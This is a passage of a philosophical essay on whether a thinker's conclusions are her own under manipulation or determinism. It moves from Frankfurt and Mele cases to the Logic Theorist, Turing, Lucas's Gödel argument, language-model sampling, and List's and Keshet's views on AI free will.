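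In *System Reliabilism and Basic Beliefs*, Palermos (2021) complains that epistemologists have hardly developed the notion of integration, and he connects it with whether a belief is open to defeat. He thinks a person holds a basic belief responsibly if she is aware of nothing that counts against it and is able to become aware of such things. This suggests a test for Truetemp. Suppose the device breaks and makes him believe it is 30 degrees while there is frost on the inside of the window. If he goes on believing it, the device is not integrated with the rest of his mind. If he notices the frost and begins to doubt, the device is already becoming one source among others that he can check, although he does not know it is there. The woman who believes in broccoli would pass this test, because she would presumably listen to a doctor who told her that the newspaper had been wrong.

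### An intervener who never intervenes

Truetemp's surgeon actually gives him his beliefs, whereas the prankster who was ready to distract Clare from Euclid's proof never had to. McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* summarises Frankfurt's original example of someone who is ready to intervene but doesn't need to. Black wants Jones to shoot Smith, and has secretly arranged to make Jones do it if he is about to fail. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he seems responsible for it.

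The example can be adapted to belief. Black wants a juror to believe that the defendant robbed a safe, and has fitted her with a device that will give her this belief if she shows signs of remaining undecided. She learns that the defendant's fingerprints were on the safe and that he had no innocent reason to touch it. She concludes that he did it, and the device stays off. She could not have avoided this belief, yet she reached it by her own reasoning, endorses it, and can tell the other jurors why she holds it, just as if Black had never existed.

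She may still have had an alternative, because if the device had acted, she would have believed that the defendant was guilty without reaching that belief by reasoning. Black could use a better device that would lead her through the reasoning about the fingerprints step by step, but it is unclear whether that reasoning would be hers. So the case shows that a conclusion can be a person's own even if she could not have avoided the belief. It is weaker evidence that the conclusion could be her own if she could not have avoided the reasoning either.

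Incompatibilists also ask how Black can tell in time what the juror will do. If some earlier sign guarantees that she will convict, her conclusion was already determined, and they will not grant that it was free. If nothing guarantees it, she had a real alternative until the last moment. This objection is serious in Jones's case, where they want the decision left open. It matters less in the juror's case because chance would not make her conclusion any more her own, as with the woman at the window.

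Because Black's device was in place, the juror would have believed that the defendant was guilty even if his fingerprints had not been on the safe. Her situation as a whole made her belief independent of the evidence, but the reasoning she actually used was sensitive to it. Without the fingerprints, that reasoning would have left her undecided, and only then would the device have switched on. To find out whether a conclusion is responsive to reasons, we therefore have to examine the process that produced it and ignore any backup that would have replaced that process.

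### Manipulation arguments

Incompatibilists can drop the demand for alternatives and argue that a determined person is not the source of what she does. McKenna thinks that between philosophers who approach freedom in this way, the dispute about determinism largely comes down to manipulation arguments. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the general form. Restated for belief, it goes:

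1. A thinker whom someone has manipulated in a certain way does not reach her conclusion freely.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom distinguishes her from an ordinary thinker in a deterministic universe.
3. So an ordinary thinker in a deterministic universe does not reach her conclusions freely.

The thinker in the first step must meet every condition that compatibilists place on freedom, because otherwise they could say that she fails one of them.

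In a well-known thought experiment from 1995, the American philosopher Alfred Mele described two academics, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything. Beth is as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and just as wholeheartedly, but she seems less free.

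To make the case about belief, suppose Ann and Beth are historians and the brainwashers change Beth's standards of evidence. Ann learned from several embarrassing mistakes to distrust documents that suit her theories. Beth used to trust anything in old handwriting, but wakes up one day as careful as Ann. A week later, both examine a letter dated 1640, notice that the paper was made a century later, and conclude that the letter is a forgery.

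Beth deserves no credit for having become careful. But she did notice that the paper was the wrong age, and she would have accepted the letter if it had been the right age. McKenna draws a similar distinction about action. He holds that a manipulated person is as responsible as anyone for what she goes on to do, but is responsible for fewer things, because she is not responsible for the character she acts from. Likewise, Beth is responsible for her conclusion about the letter, while Ann can also take credit for the standards that led her to hers.

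If the brainwashers had instead made Ann as credulous as Beth used to be, she would have accepted the letter, and Wolf's asymmetry would let us say that Beth is free while this Ann is not. De Marco and Cyr describe two of Mele's later cases that challenge this answer. In the first, a team of psychologists gives Sally, a kind woman, the values of Chuck, a killer. In the second, the team gives Chuck her kindness. Many people think Chuck deserves no credit for his good deeds, just as Sally deserves no blame for her bad ones. Perhaps they are thinking of his new character, which he did nothing to earn.

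Derk Pereboom's argument uses four cases and tries to leave compatibilists no place to object. In each of them Professor Plum reasons in a self-interested way and decides to kill Ms White. In a version about belief, he could reason in a suspicious way and conclude that she has been stealing from the college:

1. Neuroscientists produce each state of Plum's reasoning as it happens.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason suspiciously much of the time, but they cannot control him now.
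3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason like this before he was old enough to resist.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, and it made him equally suspicious.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not free in the first case. He then argues that no case differs from the next in any relevant way, and concludes that Plum is not free in the fourth case either.

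The first case is the difficult one. If the scientists produce Plum's every thought, they determine whether he would have changed his mind on finding that White's accounts were in order, and several critics have complained that this bypasses his agency altogether. In a later version, which De Marco and Cyr quote, the scientists only press a button that makes Plum very egoistic just before he starts to reason, and he does the rest himself. A button that made him very suspicious would be rather like a sleepless night, and we still treat the conclusions people draw after one as their own. So in the belief version, the first step of Pereboom's argument is most convincing when the scientists do Plum's thinking for him, which is also when he least resembles an ordinary thinker.

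### The designed thinker

Mele's zygote argument avoids this difficulty, because nobody interferes with the thinker once he exists. Schlosser says in *Manipulation and the zygote argument* that it is widely considered the strongest version of the manipulation argument. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, so she can work out which fertilised egg, or zygote, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman, Mary. The child, Ernie, grows up normally and does what Diana planned. Many people think he is not responsible for it.

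Suppose Ernie becomes an engineer, and Diana wants him to conclude, at thirty, that a certain bridge is unsafe. He inspects it, finds a crack in a girder, calculates the load and reaches that conclusion. Diana planned all this, but Ernie would have judged the bridge safe if the girder had been sound. Now suppose another goddess wants him to reach the same conclusion whatever the condition of the girder. She chooses a zygote that will grow into a man so afraid of bridges that he condemns every one he inspects. Her Ernie also reaches the conclusion she planned, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the state of the bridge. Both goddesses planned in equal detail, so the planning cannot explain why only the first Ernie seems to have found out about the bridge for himself.

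Fischer makes a related point about action in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. If Ernie's parents had conceived him in the ordinary way, but specifically intending him to do this thing thirty years later, their intention would not affect whether he is responsible for it as an adult. Fischer thinks Diana's intention matters no more than theirs.

In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) poses a dilemma for defenders of manipulation arguments. If the manipulation takes away the victim's responsibility, there is a relevant difference between the victim and ordinary people, and the second step of the argument fails. If it does not, the argument doesn't need the manipulation, and we should be able to find unmanipulated determined people who seem not to be responsible. An incompatibilist might cite the case of Natalie from De Marco and Cyr's survey, a kind woman who wakes up murderous after a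 strange electromagnetic storm, though a storm that replaces someone's values overnight is hardly an ordinary cause either.

Indeterminism does not obviously help. De Marco and Cyr also describe Paru, a kind woman whom manipulators have made murderous. It is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. If she kills one of them, she still seems not to be responsible. Likewise, if it had been undetermined whether Beth would first notice the paper or the ink, her new standards would be no more her own. This is a problem for libertarians as well as compatibilists. Libertarians can answer that Paru, like Beth, was manipulated in mid-life, and that it is much harder to construct a convincing case of this kind in which someone designs the agent from the start.

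The philosopher Patrick Todd replaced Diana with God, and asked whether God could blame Ernie for a murder that God had planned. It seems that God could not, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that compatibilism is false. Diana would be in no better position to scold Ernie for an error in his calculations. But a lorry driver stuck at the closed bridge can still ask Ernie why he thinks it is unsafe, and "Diana made me think so" would not answer the question. Ernie is answerable for his conclusion even if his designer is in no position to criticize it.

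### Mechanisms, and McKenna's harder line

Compatibilists can reply that the victim of manipulation is not free, and explain how ordinary people differ. Fischer and Ravizza (1998) hold that people are responsible for actions that come from a reasons-responsive mechanism of their own, and that they make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. Breyer and Greco modelled their account of belief on this one. On either account, the standards that Beth woke up with are not yet hers. They may become hers after she has worked with them for some months, seen where they lead and come to think of them as her way of judging documents. Ernie has had thirty years to do the same. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* reports that, for Fischer, an agent can be responsible even if someone designed him from the start and intentionally determined what he would do. The same would apply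 to a reasoner whose dispositions someone else shaped from the beginning, as developers do when they train a language model, if it could take responsibility at all.

McKenna thinks that such replies only postpone the problem, because an incompatibilist can describe a victim who meets whatever condition a compatibilist adds. For instance, the brainwashers could make Beth regard her new standards as her own and give her false memories of having learned them. Fischer and Ravizza could say that she lacks proper grounds for regarding the standards as her own. But if the brainwashers had spent a year giving her real evidence that the standards work, it would be harder to say what she is missing.

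McKenna therefore advises compatibilists to revise the incompatibilist's example until the victim meets all the compatibilist conditions for freedom, and then deny that the victim is unfree. He works backwards from Pereboom's fourth case, in which Plum is an ordinary man who can feel remorse, resentment and pride. An open-minded person would not assume either that this Plum is free or that he isn't. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, she should be equally undecided about the first. McKenna concludes only that the manipulated Plum is not clearly unfree, which falls short of showing that he is free.

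His strategy works better for belief than for murder. Someone who hesitates to blame a killer whose actions were determined may readily say that an accountant whose reasoning was determined worked out for herself that the books were false. If we start with the accountant, we bring more than indecision to the case of the manipulated thinker. Even without manipulation, new parents and religious converts sometimes report large changes in their values that they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we do not usually say that their later beliefs belong to someone else.

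### One theorem, four ways

Tom still thinks there are only finitely many primes, because he has never understood why Euclid's proof adds one. Someone could change his mind in at least four ways.

A surgeon could implant in Tom the belief that there is no largest prime. Tom would wake up sure of it, and if Ruth asked him why, he would say that it was obvious. The opposite belief would have seemed just as obvious if the surgeon had implanted that instead. Like Truetemp, Tom would have a true belief but no reason for it. Ruth could not ask what convinced him, since nothing did, but she could ask why he goes on believing it without a reason.

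Or the surgeon could implant a premise. Tom wakes up believing that if you multiply the primes on any list and add one, dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of one. He already knows that every whole number above one has a prime factor, and he works out the rest of the proof. He does the reasoning himself, but one of its premises came from the surgeon. He can defend the theorem until Ruth asks why the remainder is always one. But he can test the premise. With 2, 3 and 5 he gets 31, which leaves a remainder of one when divided by each of them, and if he thinks about why, he will soon be able to justify the premise without relying on the implant.

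Suppose the surgeon had instead implanted the false premise that multiplying the first few primes together and adding one always gives a prime. The theorem follows from this too. Tom might test the premise with 2, then with 2 and 3, and so on up to 11, and get 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, which are all prime. Including 13 gives 30,031, which is 59 times 509. Tom would have reached a true conclusion by valid reasoning from a false premise, but the surgeon would have left him able to discover that the premise was false.

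An implanted rule of inference is harder to detect. Imagine that Tom follows Euclid as far as the claim that every finite list of primes leaves one out, but doesn't see that there must therefore be infinitely many primes. The surgeon gives him a disposition to take that step, and it now strikes him as obvious. If he wonders whether the step is sound, he may use the same rule to check it. This is less troubling than it sounds, because nobody acquired their first rules of inference by argument, which itself requires rules. What matters is whether the rest of his mind could expose a bad rule. If the surgeon had instead implanted the faulty pattern of Tom's argument about whales, Tom would soon have concluded that all penguins are mammals, and what he knows about penguins would have led him to question the rule.

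Finally, Ruth could teach Tom the proof. She multiplies 2, 3 and 5, adds one, and has him divide the result by each of the three. Tom objects that 31 is prime, and asks whether that always happens. She shows him 30,031, which is the product of the primes up to 13, plus one. She points out that its prime factors, 59 and 509, were missing from the list, and that Euclid's proof requires only a missing prime.

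| How Tom gets the theorem | Does it come from his own reasoning? | Does he endorse it? | Can he answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted conclusion | No | Perhaps, until he hears about the surgeon | Only for keeping it |
| Implanted premise | In part | Yes, if he trusts the premise | Yes, as far as the premise |
| Implanted rule | Yes, by a rule he was given | Yes, though he may be using the rule to judge | Yes, if he can show by examples that the rule works |
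| Taught proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second column uses the looser sense of being a source. In the strict sense, Tom is not the source of the theorem in any row, and neither is Ruth, who also had a teacher. Frankfurt would look mainly at the third column. He held that how freely a person acts does not depend on the origin of the conditions that led him to act, so by this standard an implanted belief that Tom wholeheartedly accepts could be as much Tom's own as one he was taught.

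Teaching and implanting can produce the same belief with the same certainty. But when Ruth teaches Tom, she has to convince him that the proof is right. If she had made a mistake, he might have caught it, as he nearly did with 31. The surgeon does not need to convince Tom, and could have implanted a mistake just as easily.

Much real teaching is less respectful than Ruth's. Huxley called education "the formation of habits", which we first perform with effort and then mechanically. Many children learn by repetition that seven eights are 56 before they can say why. Pereboom's third case, in which a community trains Plum before he can resist, describes much of childhood. Drilling is closer to implanting a belief than to showing someone a proof. But a child who has learned her tables can later lay out seven rows of eight coins and count them, and a good teacher encourages her to. Indoctrinators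 try to prevent such checking, often by teaching that only bad people would want to do it.

A very good surgeon might give Tom all of Ruth's understanding, so that he could follow the proof, meet objections to it and notice a missing line. He would then pass every test she passes and differ from her only in his history. This would be more like removing a cataract than implanting a belief. A patient who sees a ship on the horizon after cataract surgery owes her sight to the surgeon, but the surgeon did not decide what she would see. If Huxley's Power worked in this way, Huxley's conclusions would be his own. He would depend on the Power to restore his understanding every morning, much as people already depend on sleep.

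## The program that proves theorems

Tom already knew about penguins when the surgeon gave him a new rule of inference, so he could test the rule against them. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon started with little besides rules when they designed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. The program looks for proofs in elementary logic, and many people regard it as the first artificial intelligence program. Before it ran on a computer, they simulated parts of it by hand. Shrager (2026) reports in *Executable Archaeology* that family members and students played the components. None of them had to understand the theorem, so if they produced a proof, it would be hard to say whose conclusion it was.

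### How the Logic Theorist searched

The program took its problems from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. A proof there is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or something that follows from these by a rule of inference. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) point out that such rules are "permissive, not mandatory". The rules allow so many steps that anyone who tried them at random would almost always run out of time or memory before finding the proof.

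The Logic Theorist therefore worked backward from the statement it had to prove. It tried these methods in order:

- Substitution: find an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the goal when other expressions replace its letters.
- Detachment: to prove B, find a known theorem of the form "A implies B", and try to prove A.
- Chaining: to prove "a implies c", find a known theorem "a implies b" and try to prove "b implies c" (forward chaining), or find "b implies c" and try to prove "a implies b" (backward chaining).

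Detachment and chaining usually leave a new statement to prove. The program added each one to a list of subproblems and applied the same methods to it. To save time, it tried substitutions only in theorems that resembled the goal, for instance in how many different letters they contained. This ruled out about nine theorems in ten.

Newell and his colleagues describe how the program proved "p implies p" using the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)", both of which it already had.

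1. It tried substitution and found no theorem similar enough to the goal.
2. It tried detachment. Putting "not-p" for q in "p implies (q or p)" gives "p implies (not-p or p)". *Principia* defines "A implies B" as "not-A or B", so this is the same as "p implies (p implies p)". The goal would then follow if the program could prove p. But p can be any statement, including a false one, so this led nowhere.
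3. It tried forward chaining. It had "p implies (p or p)", so it only needed "(p or p) implies p".
4. It tried substitution on this new problem and found the axiom.

The conclusion follows logically from the axiom and the earlier theorem, but logic did not require the detour through step 2. The program took it because its programmers had put detachment before chaining. Newell and colleagues write that the program and the task together "uniquely" determine what the machine does, including its dead ends. They add that in practice they could predict its behaviour in detail only by working through the program by hand.

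The program proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems when it received them in order and could use each theorem it had already proved. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. What it could prove depended heavily on what it already had in memory. It proved theorem 2.12, that p implies not-not-p, in about ten seconds when it had the earlier theorems, but failed when it had only the axioms. With the axioms and one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Having more theorems could also slow it down. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes when the program had all the earlier theorems to explore, and about 15 when it had only the axioms and one theorem.

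Tom makes the kind of mistake Boole had in mind when he draws a conclusion that does not follow. The Logic Theorist, if it was working properly, only failed to find conclusions that did. But it could be hard to tell whether it was working properly. Shaw recalled that the worst bugs came late, when the program no longer crashed and its odd behaviour could be either a fault or a legitimate part of the search. Shrager had the same trouble when he ran a 1963 version on an interpreter he had written for its obsolete language. He finally traced one fault to a routine for copying lists. His code seemed to match the manual, but a set of punched cards from 1962 showed that the original routine worked differently. Kripke would not have been surprised that the machine's behaviour could not settle the matter, and that Shrager had to find out what its designers had meant it to do. After the repair, the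 program proved 16 of the 23 theorems he gave it.

### A shorter proof and its author

Theorem 2.85, near the end of the chapter, is that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. The Logic Theorist found a shorter and more direct proof than the one in *Principia*. O'Leary tried to reconstruct the *Principia* proof in *The propositional logic of Principia Mathematica and some of its forerunners* and found that one line does not follow from the theorems it cites. The line is true, and the proof works if one derives that line another way. O'Leary suspects that Whitehead and Russell proved the wrong intermediate result.

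Simon wrote to Russell about his program's success. Russell answered that he was delighted by this example of "the superiority of your machine to Whitehead and me". Albert C. Lewis, who quotes the reply in *Problem-Solving*, his review of Simon's autobiography, thinks Simon missed the sarcasm.

Newell, Shaw and Simon also wrote a short article on their results and listed the Logic Theorist as a co-author. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* says the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was evidently unwilling to publish a paper by a machine. Another version is that the editor did not think a new proof of such an elementary theorem was worth printing. A logician quoted in Pratt (2011), *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, writes that the journal "apparently" rejected it. The rejection seems likely, but the reason is uncertain.

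The Logic Theorist had a better claim to credit for the proof than the three men did, in the looser sense of being its source, because none of them had found it. The program could print every step it had taken, but it could not defend an axiom. If a referee had asked why anyone should accept that p implies "q or p", its human co-authors would have had to reply, because they were answerable for the proof.

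Spinoza would not have called the program's conclusion free, because the program did not understand why the theorem was true. Newell and colleagues tell readers unfamiliar with logic that they can ignore what the symbols mean and think of the program as rearranging the symbols until the desired expression appears. A student could pass an examination this way, and we would say she had found the proofs but had not yet learned any logic.

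### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She wrote that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and could follow an analysis, but could not anticipate any truths.

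Lovelace's phrase "know how to order" covers two cases. A teacher might give a pupil Euclid's proof and order her to write it out line by line, or order her to find a proof herself, even if the teacher doesn't know one. Newell, Shaw and Simon knew how to order a search, but they did not know the new proof of theorem 2.85. So Lovelace's claim about what machines can do may be true of the Logic Theorist, but it does not follow that the program originated nothing.

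Alan Turing discussed Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He asked who could be certain that his own original work had not just grown from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. Tom learned Euclid's proof from Ruth, but if he later proves something new about primes, we will not give her all the credit.

Turing also considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from his own creative act and reflected no credit on the machine. But he thought that people who find the claim convincing tend to assume, mistakenly, that as soon as a mind has a fact, it also has all the consequences of that fact. If this were true, nobody would need to work out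 a proof, and Newell, Shaw and Simon would have known the Logic Theorist's new proof as soon as they had written the program.

Surprise is poor evidence of originality, since the results of a roulette wheel are also surprising. The proof of theorem 2.85 is better evidence, because it was correct as well as unexpected, and other logicians could check it. Turing came closer to this standard in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast in May 1951. He said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something, rather than that its behaviour was already implicit in the program and the originality was entirely theirs.

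In the same talk, Turing observed that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a program completely determines what a computer does. He suggested that our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that we may really have free will but nobody can tell this from our behaviour. In the second case, a machine that imitated us perfectly would still be a sham. He did not know how to decide between these. In either case, he thought, a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will. Its designers could achieve this by connecting it to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but they did not need to, because it is easy to build a deterministic machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who does not know how it works. He added that a random element would not solve the main problem of getting a machine to think.

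Turing left out the compatibilist's answer, that people have free will and that it consists in something determinism does not rule out, such as responsiveness to reasons. If compatibilists are right, behaviour can provide evidence of free will. For example, we could change the axioms and see whether the machine stopped proving theorems that no longer followed.

These questions now concern complex programs too. According to OpenAI, by October 2026 one of its AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs.

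### The program that could have castled

Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett reject the common view that a program cannot do anything except what it does. In *Who's Afraid of Determinism?* (2002), they imagine two chess programs, A and B, playing each other repeatedly on the same computer. The programs vary their games using a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates irregular-looking numbers by a fixed rule. If someone resets everything to its starting state, the whole series repeats move for move. Without a reset, the games differ, and A wins far more often than B over thousands of them.

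Suppose A loses a game after failing to castle, a move that brings the king to safety behind a rook. Could it have castled? If we replay the game exactly, with the same numbers from the generator, A will fail to castle every time. Taylor and Dennett think that to learn what A can do, we should instead change the position slightly or let the generator supply a different number. If A castles in many of these games, it could have castled in the game it lost, in the sense that matters for explaining how it plays.

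A third program, C, does not castle in any of these games because its author forgot to include the move. A does not castle either, and both programs are deterministic, but a programmer who wants to improve them needs to know that A missed a move that was available to it but not to C. Similarly, the Logic Theorist failed to prove theorem 2.12 from the axioms alone but succeeded with one hint, so its methods were adequate to the problem. Wolf needed a similar distinction between Clare, who could easily have followed Euclid's proof, and Tom, who could not.

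An incompatibilist can accept all of this, including that A can castle in the sense that a pianist on a train can play the piano. But he is asking whether A could have castled in that very game, with the same code, position and number from the generator. It could not, and what A does in other games is irrelevant to that question. This is the consequence argument again, with the code and the number in place of the laws of nature and the past.

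Taylor and Dennett reply that A would gain nothing if it could have castled in exactly the same circumstances. We could replace the generator with a radioactive sample, so that the next number really was undetermined. A would then satisfy the incompatibilist's condition, but it would play no better, and an observer could not tell the difference. The incompatibilist may still say that neither version of A is free, because the code settles the move in one and chance settles it in the other, whereas a free agent settles it herself. He then has to explain what her settling it adds to code and chance, which libertarians have always found difficult.

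His position is weaker for conclusions than for chess moves. Castling and not castling may both be reasonable, but nobody would trust the Logic Theorist if the same axioms and steps could have led it to print either "p implies p" or its denial.

### Lucas and the sentence no machine can prove

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he could show that no machine reasons as we do. His argument, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), relies on a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine could apply, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel proved that in any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a true statement that the system cannot prove. *Stephen Cole Kleene*, a memoir of the American logician, mentions that the theorem applies to the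 system of *Principia Mathematica*.

Gödel's theorem concerns systems that can express facts about numbers, so it does not apply to the small part of *Principia* that the Logic Theorist's problems came from. O'Leary notes that the axioms there are enough to derive every statement of propositional logic that is true whatever its letters stand for. When the program failed, there was a proof it had not found.

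Gödel constructed a sentence about numbers, G, that is true if and only if the system cannot prove G. Suppose the system did prove G. A machine could check that proof by calculation, so the system could also prove that G is provable, which amounts to denying G. The system would then be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

Lucas argued as follows:

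1. Whatever a machine can establish by fixed rules corresponds to what some formal system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot prove.
3. We can see that G is true.
4. So we are not that machine.

Adding G to the machine's axioms would not help, because the enlarged system would have a new sentence of the same kind. Lucas concluded that no machine could be a complete model of a mind.

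The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam had made in 1960, is that the third step is too strong. We can see that *if* the system is consistent, G is true, but the system can prove this conditional too. To get from the conditional to G, we would have to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If Lucas is a machine, he too can establish only the conditional for his own G, unless he can know that he is consistent.

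Lucas answered that people are fallible but not inconsistent in the way that matters. An inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people who discover that two of their beliefs conflict give one up. But many contradictions go undiscovered, and engineers could build a machine that also withdraws a statement when it finds a conflict. Logicians, including Frege, have been confident in systems that turned out to be inconsistent. The American logician Alonzo Church hoped that his own system differed enough from Gödel's to escape the result about consistency. Kleene (1981), who had been Church's student, recalls that it did escape, but only because it was inconsistent and one could therefore prove anything in it, including its consistency.

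The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, but Ruth and everyone else can assert it and be right. This hardly shows that Ruth's mind is of a higher kind than his. Turing had made a similar point in 1950, writing that we may feel superior when we find a question that one machine cannot answer, but other machines might be able to answer it.

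Even if Lucas were right, people would not be free from necessity. His argument, if it works, shows that no formal system can prove everything a mind can prove. The past and the laws of nature could still determine what the mind will conclude, in ways that no machine can calculate. And if Ruth followed Gödel's reasoning to the end and knew that the system was consistent, she could no more doubt G than she can doubt Euclid's theorem.

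## The language model that gives reasons for its answers

The Logic Theorist could print every step of a proof, but it could not give a referee a reason to accept the axiom that p implies "q or p". A present-day language model can, and it will probably write that "q or p" needs only one of its parts to be true, so p is enough. This is a good reason to accept the axiom, but it may not be how the model reached its answer. Developers train these models on enormous numbers of explanations, so a model could produce one that played no part in its answer.

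### From probabilities to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation. Billions of other numbers, the model's weights, determine how the activations change at each layer. The final calculation gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A separate rule picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

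Suppose someone tells a model that the street is dry this morning and that rain would have left it wet, and asks whether it rained in the night. To keep the example small, let there be only three possible answers: "no" with a probability of 0.7, "yes" with 0.2 and "perhaps" with 0.1. (A good model would be much surer.)

If the rule is to take the likeliest token, the answer is "no" every time, apart from rare cases where rounding differs between computers. If the computer samples instead, it draws a number between 0 and 1 and prints "no" if the number is below 0.7, "yes" if it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and "perhaps" if it is higher. Developers can make less likely tokens come up more or less often with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = ½ the probabilities become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01 before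 rescaling, and about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 after it. At T = 2 the rescaled probabilities are about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

Sampling gives the model alternatives, since the same weights and prompt can produce "no" on one run and "yes" on the next. But suppose the model prints "yes" because the number drawn was 0.83. Only the draw explains why it printed "yes" rather than "no" this time, and the draw had nothing to do with the street. It therefore doesn't make the answer any more the model's own, just as chance would not have helped the woman at the window. The number also usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, so the run would repeat exactly if someone reset everything, as Taylor and Dennett's chess games did.

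If anything here belongs to the model, the probabilities do. They depend on the evidence. If we replace "dry" with "wet" in the prompt, most of the probability will move to "yes". Always choosing the most likely token preserves this dependence, and sampling weakens it but doesn't remove it.

Sampling also affects the reasons a model gives. Once it has printed "yes", that word becomes part of the text it uses to calculate what comes next. If the user asks why, the model may well suggest that the street dried before dawn. This reason came after the answer, so it cannot have produced it. Reasoning models, which are newer, write out a series of steps before they answer, so those steps can be among the causes of the answer.

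### List's three conditions

List thinks that an AI system could have free will even if its algorithms are deterministic. He requires three things:

- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does.

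List would judge whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to describe it as meeting them. Dennett proposed that anything we can usefully predict by treating it as an agent is an agent. List regards successful explanation only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

List responds to the objection that it is absurd to attribute beliefs to a system trained to predict text. He cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who point out that an accurate internal picture of the world might be very helpful for predicting text. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models form fairly consistent representations of where places are and when events happened.

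List's account of alternative possibilities relies on describing the same system at two levels. The model that always prints its most likely token can only answer "no", given its exact weights and activations. But we could also say that it represents the street as dry and aims to answer correctly. Many different sets of activations fit that description, and a few of them might lead to "perhaps", so more than one answer is possible relative to it. List thinks free will requires only this kind of possibility, because it is the kind political scientists assume when they explain why people vote for one party and not another.

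Even a coin has this kind of possibility. If we describe it only as spinning in the air, both heads and tails are possible, even if its exact motion determines how it will land. List can reply that a coin does not choose anything, but then agency is what distinguishes the voter from the coin, and the alternatives add little to the case for the voter's freedom. They add even less to the case for free conclusions. A voter may have good reasons for either of two parties, whereas a model that represents the street as dry, and the rain as certain to have wetted it, can answer "yes" only by making a mistake. Anselm would not have counted the ability to make that mistake as part of its freedom.

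Causal control is easier to apply to conclusions. On List's account, a belief controls an answer if the system would not have given that answer without the belief, and would still have given it in similar circumstances with the belief. So if the model's representation of the street controls its answer, the model should keep answering "no" when the user rewords the question, and stop if its representation changes.

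A chess computer fails List's test. We could describe it as considering the legal moves and choosing the best, or as a device that maps each board position to the next. List thinks the second description explains the computer equally well and is arguably simpler, so ascribing free will to it would be an over-interpretation. He says the same about a thermostat.

A language model may do no better than the chess computer. It too maps one thing to another, in this case a text to a set of probabilities. List answers that some systems are too complex to explain in practice without mentioning beliefs and goals. But nobody could write out a table with a move for every chess position either. The only practical way to state the chess computer's rule is to say that it picks the move with the highest value, and List concedes in a footnote that this may bring choice back in. The two machines then seem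 to differ only in degree. List might accept this, since he thinks judgements of free will can come in degrees.

List does not claim that any existing system has free will, but the philosopher Frank Martela does. In a 2025 paper, Martela argues that agents built on language models have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from physical free will. His examples include Voyager, a program that explores the computer game Minecraft and sets its own tasks. List agrees with much of Martela's approach but rejects the distinction because it may suggest that functional free will is inferior. He holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, in people as well as in machines.

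### Keshet's argument against authorship

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches the opposite conclusion about language models. His subject is moral responsibility, but his argument also bears on whether a model's conclusions are its own:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to attribute its actions to itself.
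3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to attribute actions to themselves, so they lack this free will.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame the first person but not the second, because only the deception expresses a commitment the person can answer for.

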